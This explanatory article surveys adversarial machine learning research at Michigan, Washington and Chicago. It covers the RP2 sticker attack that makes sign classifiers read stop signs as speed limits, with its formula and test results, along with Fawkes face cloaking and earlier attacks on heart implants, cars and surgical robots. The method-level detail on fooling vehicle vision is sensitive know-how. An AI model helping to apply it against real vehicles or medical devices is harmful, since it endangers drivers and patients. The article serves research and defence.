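# Adversarial machine learning at Michigan, Washington and Chicago: attacks on physical systems and tools that protect people

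## What are adversarial perturbations, and who studies them at Michigan, Washington and Chicago?

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how developers can prevent it. Much of the field concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small to notice, calculated to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the usual example, a photograph of a panda. A network labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person.

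Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Security researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Washington later used the idea to mislead machines that sense the physical world, for instance with stickers on a road sign. Those at the University of Chicago's SAND Lab built it into software that people run on their own photographs or artwork before posting them, so that models trained on those images learn the wrong thing.

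### From an image to a score, and back again

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. Here the values range from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The last layer produces a score for each label, such as "panda" or "ostrich", and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier only names what an image shows, while a detector also finds where the objects are.

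Training means finding good weights. Developers measure the network's error with a single number, the loss, which gets lower as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. They then compute the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. They shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this over many labelled images.

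The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shift each pixel in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, the attacker instead lowers the loss on that label. The attacker can compute these gradients with backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes gradients for training.

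Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest change that works. Let $x$ be the image, $d$ the change, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants:

$$\min_d \; \|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+d)=t \;\text{ and }\; x+d\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $\|d\|$ is the size of the change, and the second condition keeps all $n$ pixel values within the valid range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the sum of $c\|d\|$ and the loss on the label $t$. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the output towards $t$. They adjusted the constant $c$ to look for the smallest change that still produced $t$. They found a perturbation that was hard to see for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one test they got AlexNet, an influential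 image classifier of the time, to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect also appears in linear classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, the classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5. A positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". One picture scores −2.5, which the standard conversion, the logistic function, turns into a 92% probability of "cat".

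The attacker now adds 0.01, a hundredth of an input's range, to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes raise the score by 5, from −2.5 to +2.5, and the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 92%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The change to each input does not depend on the size of the image, but the change in the score grows with $n$, which is large for images.

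The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker picked plus or minus 0.01 at random for each input, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.16. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while calculated perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

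Goodfellow and colleagues carried the linear argument over to deep networks. They treated the loss as if it were a straight line in the neighbourhood of the image and took a single step:

$$d = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. This is the fast gradient sign method. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, one deep network got 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. That $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the brightness range, but the digits are practically black and white and people read the altered ones without trouble. On a colour photograph, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough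 to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a larger network.

Linearity may not explain the weakness of deep networks. Many of them are made of linear pieces, and the explanation assumes that the network behaves as a single piece around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from a clean image to its fast-gradient counterpart crosses many pieces, more densely packed than along random directions. This weakens the explanation but doesn't affect the attack, which only needs the gradient to give a useful direction. The worked example is best read as proof that a large number of inputs is sufficient for the effect in a linear model.

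A perturbation can also be "small" in different ways. The fast gradient sign method limits how much any one pixel may change, and the formula of Szegedy and colleagues limits the overall size of the change. Other attacks limit the number of pixels changed. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe one that changed a single pixel per image and fooled three networks on about 71% of the images tested. A sticker on a road sign, which anyone can see, is closer to this last kind because it changes a limited area a great deal.

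The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means adding perturbed images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their network's error on digits perturbed by the fast gradient method from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still misclassified a digit, its average confidence was 81.4%, so its confidence was little help in spotting errors.

### The vocabulary of attacks

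In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a sender of junk mail might write "fr33" instead of "free" to get a message past a spam filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model. The same sender could open hundreds of mail accounts and report junk as legitimate in all of them. A filter trained on those reports would then let through even plainly worded junk.

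A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can change. People buying a bicycle lock choose one informally when they decide whether to worry about a passer-by with pliers or a gang with power tools. For road traffic, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assumed an attacker who cannot control a vehicle's systems but can alter the objects it depends on. An attack or defence that works under one threat model may be worthless under another, so the first thing to check in any result is what the attacker was allowed to do.

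An attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Eykholt and colleagues chose the white-box setting partly because an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and partly because future defences should be tested against a strong attacker.

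An attacker without access to a model can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. When it does, the perturbation is said to transfer. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images computed against one small network caused a second, smaller network to err on 20% of them, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The same images fooled a classifier of a different design less than 3% of the time. Transfer does occur, but not consistently, and researchers have since done much work to make it more reliable.

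In its later layers, a network represents each image as a list of numbers. Feature space is the space of these lists, where similar images lie close together. A phone can sort holiday pictures into one album per person by converting each face into such a list and grouping the lists that are near one another. Researchers had come to treat distance in feature space as a reasonable measure of how alike two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial perturbations break that link, since two images that look the same to a person can be far apart in feature space.

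### The three groups

At Michigan, Atul Prakash works on the security of machine learning and of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical. He chairs computer science and engineering, according to his page *Atul Prakash*. His colleague Z. Morley Mao has a background in network and systems security. The University of Michigan's profile *Z. Morley Mao* lists projects on self-driving software and on cars that share sensor data. Mao's former doctoral student Yulong Cao now works on autonomous vehicles at the chip maker NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's page *Yulong Cao*.

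Kevin Fu, the third Michigan researcher, has since moved to Northeastern University in Boston, where he directs a centre for medical device security. USENIX's biography *Kevin Fu, Northeastern University* describes his subject as "analog cybersecurity", which covers threats to the physics of computing and sensing. Much of that is sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false physical signals, such as light or sound, so that it registers something that is not there.

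The Washington work centres on Tadayoshi Kohno and his students, including Ivan Evtimov, joint first author of the road-sign paper. Kohno taught in Seattle from 2006 to 2025 and is now a professor at Georgetown University, but he still co-directs the Tech Policy Lab, which remains at Washington. He lists physical attacks on computer vision among the fields his research helped to found or joined early. In 2021 he and his colleagues published work on protecting people from unwanted face recognition. The Michigan and Washington groups share people as well as a subject. Earlence Fernandes completed a doctorate with Prakash in 2017, was at Washington when the road-sign paper came out, and has since moved to the University of California, San Diego.

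Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng run the SAND Lab at Chicago. Zhao earlier studied file-sharing networks and online social networks, and moved to security and privacy in machine learning and mobile systems in 2016, according to the University of Chicago's profile *Ben Zhao*. He also founded a nonprofit, ETCH, which LightBox Expo's biography *Ben Y. Zhao* describes as an advocate for human creativity and ethical AI. Shawn Shan and Emily Wenger led the lab's face-protection tool, Fawkes, as students. Dartmouth's faculty page *Shawn Shan* now lists Shan as an assistant professor of computer science, and Duke University's faculty page *Emily Wenger* lists Wenger as an assistant professor of engineering.

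### One calculation, two uses

Fooling a car and hiding a face look like unrelated projects until one puts the mathematics side by side. Before they add anything about weather, distance or printing, Eykholt and colleagues look for the change $d$ to a picture of a road sign that solves

$$\min_d \; \lambda\|d\| + J\big(f(x+d),\,t\big)$$

This is the penalty version of the 2013 formula, with the constant now called $\lambda$. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, look for the change to a person's photograph that solves

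$$\min_d \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+d)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d|<\rho$$

$\Phi$ converts an image into its position in feature space, $x_T$ is a photograph of somebody else, and $\rho$ caps how visible the change may be. The first calculation moves a sign towards a wrong label, and the second moves a face towards a stranger's in feature space. Both search for a modest change to an image that produces a large, chosen change inside a model, but the changes take effect at different times. Altering the sign is evasion, because it fools a model that has already been trained. The change to the photograph, which Shan and colleagues call a cloak, takes effect only once someone trains a model on the cloaked picture, so it is poisoning.

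Shan and colleagues reverse the usual roles in their threat model, calling the users "attackers" and the companies that track them "targets". A technique that makes classifiers ignore perturbations would therefore be welcome in a car, but a face-recognition company could use it to strip people of their protection. Someone who wants to fool a car also needs to beat only the model in that car and can try again after a failure, while someone who posts a cloaked photograph has to beat models that other people may train years later, using a picture they can no longer change.

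## How did Washington's security researchers get from cars and medical devices to machine learning?

Tadayoshi Kohno and his colleagues at Washington spent nearly a decade attacking a heart implant, cars and a surgical robot before they turned to road signs. The weaknesses they found were in ordinary software and radio links, and most had standard fixes.

### Heart implants

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator is a small computer that sits under the skin below the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. It paces the heart with small electrical pulses and delivers a large shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors read its records and change its settings by radio, which spares the patient further surgery. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues examined whether anyone else could do the same. Kohno led the work with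 Kevin Fu, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the cardiologist William Maisel of Harvard Medical School.

The researchers tested one commercial device against three attackers: someone who had obtained a doctor's programming unit, someone who could only listen to the device's signals, and someone who could also transmit to it. The listener learned the patient's name, diagnosis and heart readings, because the device sent them unencrypted. The attacker with a transmitter could change the therapy settings, switch therapies off, or trigger a kind of shock that could set off a potentially lethal heart rhythm, according to the University of Washington's account of the study.

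The team ran these experiments on a laboratory bench, at distances of up to several centimetres, and did not try to extend the range. They knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed. The experiments showed that the implant accepted commands without checking who sent them, but gave little evidence of how likely an attack on a patient was.

Implants are hard to secure because a lock that stops an attacker may also stop an emergency doctor. Halperin and colleagues built three prototype defences that drew power from incoming radio signals instead of the implant's battery. One sounded a warning, another used cryptography to check who was asking for access, and the third exchanged a secret key through a vibration that the patient could feel. Kohno, Maisel and others later showed mock-ups of eight security systems to 13 people with cardiac implants. The study's abstract, which the security writer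 Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Security for Implantable Medical Devices*, reports that patients disliked some technically workable systems.

Fu later worked on the problem at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where he was acting director of medical device cybersecurity in 2021. Fu (2021) told a federal health advisory committee that the agency had turned devices down over cybersecurity concerns alone. A federal law on device cybersecurity took effect in March 2023, and the agency issued final guidance for manufacturers in June 2025, according to the FDA's page *Cybersecurity*. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the 2008 study.

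### Cars

For the car studies, Kohno's group joined one led by Stefan Savage at the University of California, San Diego. Working on two Chevrolet Impalas, they showed in 2010 that an attacker already connected to the car's internal network could control the engine and lights and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. UC San Diego's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), a release that includes the researchers' answers to questions, advised owners not to be overly concerned but described the work as a wake-up call.

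Critics objected to the threat model because someone who can get inside a car can simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) accepted the criticism in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* and looked for ways in that did not require the attacker to touch the car. They found them in mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, the Bluetooth link and the built-in cellular phone. Each one they exploited gave them control of the car's computer systems. Karl Koscher, one of the researchers, later said they controlled everything except the steering.

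They then considered why a criminal would want such control. In one trial they unlocked the car and started it remotely, and an accomplice without a key drove it forwards and backwards. In another they recorded conversations in the cabin. They also got two cars more than 1,000 miles apart to respond to a single command at the same time. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.

Almost all the flaws were in the interfaces between code written by different organisations. Car makers bought electronic components as finished parts, much as they bought mechanical ones, and often did not see the source code. Each supplier could test its own part against the specification, but the flaws came from assumptions that the specification left out. Checkoway and colleagues recommended well-known remedies, such as checking the length of incoming messages and refusing Bluetooth connections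 the driver had not requested.

The researchers took their results privately to General Motors and federal regulators and did not name the manufacturer in public. The company's representatives did not believe some of the findings at first. *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), a news item from the university's Allen School of computer science, credits the work with leading General Motors to hire a security team, the federal road-safety agency to set up a cybersecurity unit with its own laboratory, and the industry to create security standards and a centre for sharing information about threats. This is the university's own account, published to mark an award, although it fits the direction in which the industry moved.

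General Motors took five years to fix the vulnerable cars, according to UW CSE (2015), the same department under its earlier name, which summarised an investigation by *Wired*. Starting in November 2014, the company sent the update over the cellular connection that the researchers had used to break in. The researchers had thought that every car would have to visit a dealer, according to the *Wired* passage quoted in emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA*. *Wired* attributed the delay partly to the industry's inexperience with such attacks, and noted that the response was swift when other researchers publicly hacked a Jeep in 2015. Private disclosure kept the method away from criminals, but it also eased the pressure to act, and millions of cars stayed vulnerable in the meantime.

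### Surgical robots

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, applied the approach of the car and implant studies to the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon operates over a network. They assumed an attacker on the network between surgeon and robot. Student volunteers used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of an exercise for training surgeons. Three participants took 33 to 65 seconds under normal conditions and 229 to 745 seconds when the attacker delayed their commands by a random 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. The researchers could also make the robot ignore its operator altogether.

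The robot's emergency stop is meant to protect the patient when something goes wrong, but an attacker could trigger it with a single message and interrupt an operation. Existing security measures could block some of the attacks without noticeably slowing the robot.

Bonaci and colleagues also described an attack that alters the video or touch feedback the robot sends to the surgeon, without changing the surgeon's commands. A competent surgeon could then injure a patient by responding correctly to false information. Someone who alters a road sign can mislead software in a similar way.

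### From faulty code to misled models

By the time of the road-sign paper, the group had an established method: obtain a real device, state what the attacker could do, show a physical consequence and propose a defence. In the car studies they also told the manufacturer. Most of this method carried over to machine learning, but the way of fixing flaws did not. An engineer could fix the flaws in the Impalas by finding where the program failed to check a message and adding the check. A network that misreads an altered sign has no faulty line to correct, because it processes the altered image with the same weights that let it read ordinary signs.

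One of Kohno's projects falls between the two kinds of attack. He and his colleagues encoded an attack on a DNA sequencing machine in a strand of DNA. The DNA was a physical input, like a road sign, but the attack still broke into a computer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at Washington, thought US law could treat it as hacking, according to Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*. It was much less clear whether the law would treat a sign with stickers on it the same way.

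### Is misleading a machine the same as hacking it?

Calo and Kohno co-directed the Tech Policy Lab with Batya Friedman, who had worked on the interviews with implant patients. The lab spans Washington's law school, information school and computer science department, according to the Strauss Center, a policy institute in Texas. Calo and Kohno took up the legal question with three colleagues, including Evtimov and Fernandes from the road-sign work. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, to five invented cases.

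The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and courts have read "protected computer" broadly enough to include mobile phones. It also forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Congress wrote both rules with break-ins and sabotage in mind, but someone who misleads a machine's perception may never touch the machine.

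In one of the cases, the founder of a driverless-car company learns how to alter stop signs so that cars speed up instead of stopping. The founder takes the company's cars off the road and alters signs near a competitor's plant, and a crash injures someone. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted information to the car and so caused the damage. Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly before, particularly in cases involving public safety. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied the act to a man whose radio signal had jammed a police and emergency dispatch system.

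The defence could reply that the founder did not bypass any security measure, and that a car's camera is meant to capture whatever is on the street. It could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler had found a sequence of button presses that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the act, because the gambler had not bypassed anything.

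The next case makes the first one harder to decide. A shoplifter wears make-up that causes a shop's face-recognition cameras to identify the wearer as someone else, while human staff notice nothing odd. If altering a sign counts as transmitting false information to a computer, altering one's face arguably does too. Calo and colleagues thought most people would regard avoiding face recognition as a reasonable way to protect privacy, but they could not find a clear legal distinction between the two acts. Physical harm doesn't distinguish them, since a car that misreads a sign may hurt nobody.

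The other cases raise the same doubt. A violent man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that means nothing to people but makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. Teenagers feed misleading examples to a credit-scoring model, and an employee reconstructs patients' data from a model that recommends drug doses.

Most of the people in these stories do something wrong whatever the act says. The shoplifter steals, and the founder had no right to alter the sign. The uncertainty matters more for people who have done nothing else wrong, like the traveller in Calo and colleagues' example who wears such make-up at an airport. The government's security computers have special protection under the act, so a prosecutor might not need to show damage. Researchers also faced legal risk, because in 2018 the act had no exemption for people testing a system's safety.

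The Federal Trade Commission takes action against companies whose products are too easy to hack. Calo and colleagues also worried that if misleading a product does not count as hacking, its maker has less reason to guard against it. They acknowledged a tension in wanting a narrow definition of hacking for prosecutors and broad duties for manufacturers. To resolve it, they suggested that the commission could treat poor resistance to known attacks as an unfair practice in its own right, whether or not misleading a machine is a crime. They also asked for a clearer act and an exemption for research.

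The essay later appeared in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. In May 2024 the lab held a public discussion with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, on what hacking means in an age of AI. The lab published the discussion under the essay's title, *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024).

### Judging the whole system

In 2018 Calo and colleagues cautioned that most attacks on learned models were laboratory demonstrations, and that a real product might catch them by other means. Evtimov then examined real products while working at Microsoft. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports what a team with full access learned from attacking machine learning systems with millions of users. Kohno was a co-author.

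They found that the weaknesses were often in the program that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it received data unlike anything in their training. A decade earlier, the car studies had similarly found that the flaws were where components connected.

Looking at the whole system also revealed obstacles for the attacker. Even attackers who knew every component and weight seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can make an attack much harder. Physical perturbations were also unstable on video, where the model's output might be close to what the attacker wanted in one frame and far from it in another. A defender could use that inconsistency as a warning sign. An attack that works on a single photograph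 may therefore fail against a product that analyzes several seconds of video.

A real attacker also need not keep the perturbation small. Evtimov and colleagues cite Nassi and colleagues, who in 2019 made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false images of signs, pedestrians and lane markings. Such projections don't keep each pixel's change within a set limit, so a defence that guarantees correct answers only within such a limit offers no guarantee against them. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that no realistic scenario required the attacker's change to be imperceptible. The work inside Microsoft supports that argument, but Evtimov and colleagues did not identify the products or publish success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how common each problem was.

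Three standard habits of software security worked badly with learned models:

- **Rejecting invalid input.** A driving system ought to ignore a picture of a stop sign, but the large image collections used for training did not label printed or projected objects separately from real ones. A second model trained to spot fakes may itself be open to attack.
- **Publishing the design for others to check.** With ordinary software, many security experts favour this. With a neural network, publishing the weights gives every attacker white-box access.
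- **Sending out a quick repair.** Developers can retrain a model, but other programs may depend on the pattern of its old outputs. In some systems the engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data, and known weaknesses persisted for long periods.

Evtimov and colleagues suggested leaving the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can replace quickly. They also proposed a shared public database of failures, like the one that exists for ordinary software flaws. Their advice would help any operator, and they acknowledged that it could make it harder for people to defend themselves against face recognition used for illegitimate surveillance.

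## How can a few stickers make a network misread a stop sign?

The altered stop signs in the legal essay had a real counterpart. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an algorithm that calculates what to stick on a road sign so that a network reads it as a different sign. This was the first version of the road-sign paper from Michigan and Washington, which also had authors at Berkeley and Stony Brook. The final version, published in 2018, lists Eykholt first.

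### Why small perturbations disappear

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel exactly. On a street, the attacker can only change the object that a camera photographs, and much of a faint perturbation may not appear in the resulting image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often adversarial perturbations stop working after a picture is printed and photographed. They started with perturbed pictures that, as digital files, had confidently fooled Inception, a standard image classifier. They printed the pictures, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception. When they used the fast gradient sign method and let each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, only 5.1% of the perturbations stopped working. The figure was 93.1% for a method that makes many small changes towards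 an unlikely label, with a limit of 2 brightness steps.

The many-step methods find finer patterns, which work better in a digital file but depend on exact combinations of pixel values. In separate tests on a computer, Kurakin and colleagues found that changing brightness and contrast had little effect on most perturbations. Blur, noise and image compression were far more damaging, destroying up to 80–90% of the perturbations made by many-step methods.

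In earlier tests, researchers had pointed a phone more or less straight at a printed page, whereas a car sees a sign from a changing distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. In one attack on a detector, 32% of the perturbations failed at 0.5 metres and 86% failed at 1.5 metres.

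Greater distance did not always weaken an attack, though. A coarser perturbation, calculated against a classifier, failed 70% of the time at 0.5 metres and only 22% of the time at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to work best at a certain range. But the detector found the unaltered signs in only 28% of the photographs from 1.5 metres, so the figures for that distance probably rest on few pictures. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a perturbation that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial perturbations might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". The first version of the RP2 paper appeared later the same month.

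Someone who alters a road sign also can't control the trees and buildings behind it, whereas many digital attacks spread their changes over the whole picture.

Printers also add errors, because they cannot produce every colour and do not reproduce the others exactly. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured these errors while attacking face recognition. A perturbation spread over a whole face changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 units, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel.

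They made a large change in a small area by printing patterned spectacle frames that covered about 6% of the picture. Three of them wore the frames in front of a camera. All three avoided recognition in at least 80% of the photographs, although one needed larger frames against one of the two networks. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression, whereas stickers on a road sign have to work in far less controlled conditions.

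### The formula

RP2 keeps two ideas from the spectacles, the visible change in a limited area and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. It adds a much wider range of viewing conditions. The full calculation extends the penalty formula from the first section:

$$\min_d \; \lambda\|M\cdot d\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(d) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot d)),\,t\big)$$

As before, $d$ is the change, $f$ the classifier, $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants and $J$ the loss on that label.

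$M$ is the mask, a grid the size of the picture with a 1 wherever the attacker may alter the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the change by the mask, pixel by pixel, removes anything outside the permitted area. The 1s form an octagon for a poster that covers a whole stop sign, and a few small shapes for stickers.

The first term again keeps the change small, now only within the mask. The small $p$ denotes the measure of size, which matters when the attacker chooses where to put the stickers. In one experiment, the researchers altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign and raised the weight $\lambda$ so that the arrow would merely look faded.

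NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for the spectacles:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(d)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(d)}\;\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

$P$ is a list of colours the printer can produce, and $R(d)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation. For each colour in the perturbation, the formula multiplies together its distances to every printable colour, then adds up these products.

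Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A sticker with brightness 0.5 scores

$$|0.5-0.1|\times|0.5-0.5|\times|0.5-0.9| = 0.4\times 0\times 0.4 = 0$$

A sticker colour that exactly matches any printable colour scores zero, however far it is from the others, because one factor in the product is zero. A sticker with brightness 0.52 nearly matches a printable grey and scores about 0.003. One with brightness 0.7, halfway between two printable greys, scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Real colours have three values instead of one, but the arithmetic works the same way. The score only penalises colours that are hard to print, so the search can still accept one if it lowers the other terms enough.

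The last term makes the change work from many viewpoints. $X^V$ stands for pictures of the sign under varied conditions, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. Some of the pictures are real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light; the researchers used 34 for their posters. Others are synthetic variations that a computer made by, for example, cropping the sign differently or changing its brightness. The algorithm has to find one change for all of them. If a pattern works at five feet but fails at forty, the loss on the distant photographs stays high and the search continues.

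The alignment function $T_i$ rotates, shrinks or stretches the perturbation to match the sign in each picture $x_i$. A sign looks narrower from the side, for example, and so does any sticker on it. Without $T_i$, the algorithm would test stickers as if they weren't attached to the sign.

### Where the stickers go

Covering a sign with a poster lets the attacker alter thousands of pixels slightly, but an attentive passer-by may notice it. Evtimov and colleagues therefore tried stickers that looked like ordinary vandalism. Their first set spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" on a stop sign and worked less well than the poster. They suspected the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the network.

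They then used the algorithm to find the influential parts in two passes. The first pass allows changes anywhere on the sign and measures them with the L1 norm, which is the sum of their sizes. The second pass uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, changing one pixel by 1 and changing four pixels by 0.5 each both have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2, respectively. The L1 norm therefore penalizes spreading the change out, so the search concentrates it in the few places where it affects the network most.

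The researchers drew rectangles around the regions that the first pass had changed. These rectangles became the mask for the second pass, which calculated the final colours. For one of the two sign classifiers, this produced solid black and white blocks that could pass for abstract art. Evtimov and colleagues think the colours were so stark because a large change had to fit in a small area.

People chose the final shapes. They also adjusted the printed stickers after seeing that the camera did not capture part of the pattern. The success rates reflect this manual work as well as the algorithm.

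### Tests in the laboratory and from a car

The researchers trained two sign classifiers. They trained LISA-CNN on 17 common types of American sign from the LISA collection. It shrinks every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection, and it labelled 95.7% correctly. The team had no German stop signs to experiment on, so it replaced those in the collection with American ones.

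In the first stage, the researchers used a stationary camera to photograph each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They took pictures from up to 60 degrees to the side at the closest distance, and only head-on from 25 feet outwards. They counted a success only if the network gave the altered sign the intended wrong label and read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position, which excluded cases where the network would have been wrong anyway.

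In the second stage, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away. A team member held the sign in a mostly empty car park. They analysed every tenth frame, because a self-driving car would probably also skip frames and take a majority vote among the frames it kept. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

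| Change to the sign | Network | Intended wrong label | Success in still photographs | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | No test |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
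| Art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Poster with a faded arrow over a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | No test |

In some ways the attacks were stronger than these percentages show. The graffiti stickers failed only at distances of 10 feet or less. When the art stickers failed on video, the car was generally within about five feet of the sign, too close to react. The network mislabeled most frames in every video, so a majority vote across frames would also have been wrong. When the network did not read the right-turn sign as a stop sign, it still misread it as something else.

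However, the network's confidence in the wrong label was often low. It averaged 62.4% for "speed limit 45" on the sign with art stickers, compared with 96.8% for "stop" on an unaltered sign. At 5 feet and 45 degrees to the side, its confidence was 37% for "speed limit 45" and 31% for "stop". A car that ignored low-confidence readings would have rejected some of these, but it would still have had to decide what to do at the junction.

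The samples are also small. Even an attack that works 82% of the time would succeed 15 times out of 15 about once in twenty tries, if the attempts were independent. These weren't fully independent, since the photographs all showed the same sign and neighbouring video frames look much alike. The experiments show that stickers can work from many positions, but they don't give a precise success rate.

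### Microwaves, turtles and camera lenses

RP2 also works on objects other than road signs. Evtimov and colleagues calculated a sticker for a microwave oven and another for a coffee mug to fool Inception, a network trained to recognise everyday objects. Inception labelled the microwave a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, at distances of up to 20 feet. It labelled the mug a cash machine in 10 of 14 photographs, from less than a metre away, and a pitcher in the other four. These results are useful evidence because Inception was widely used and the team had not built it for the purpose.

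At about the same time, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made whole objects that fooled Inception. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made the network classify it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various sides. They also printed a baseball that the network classified as an espresso in 59 of 100. Without the patterns, Inception recognised both objects every time.

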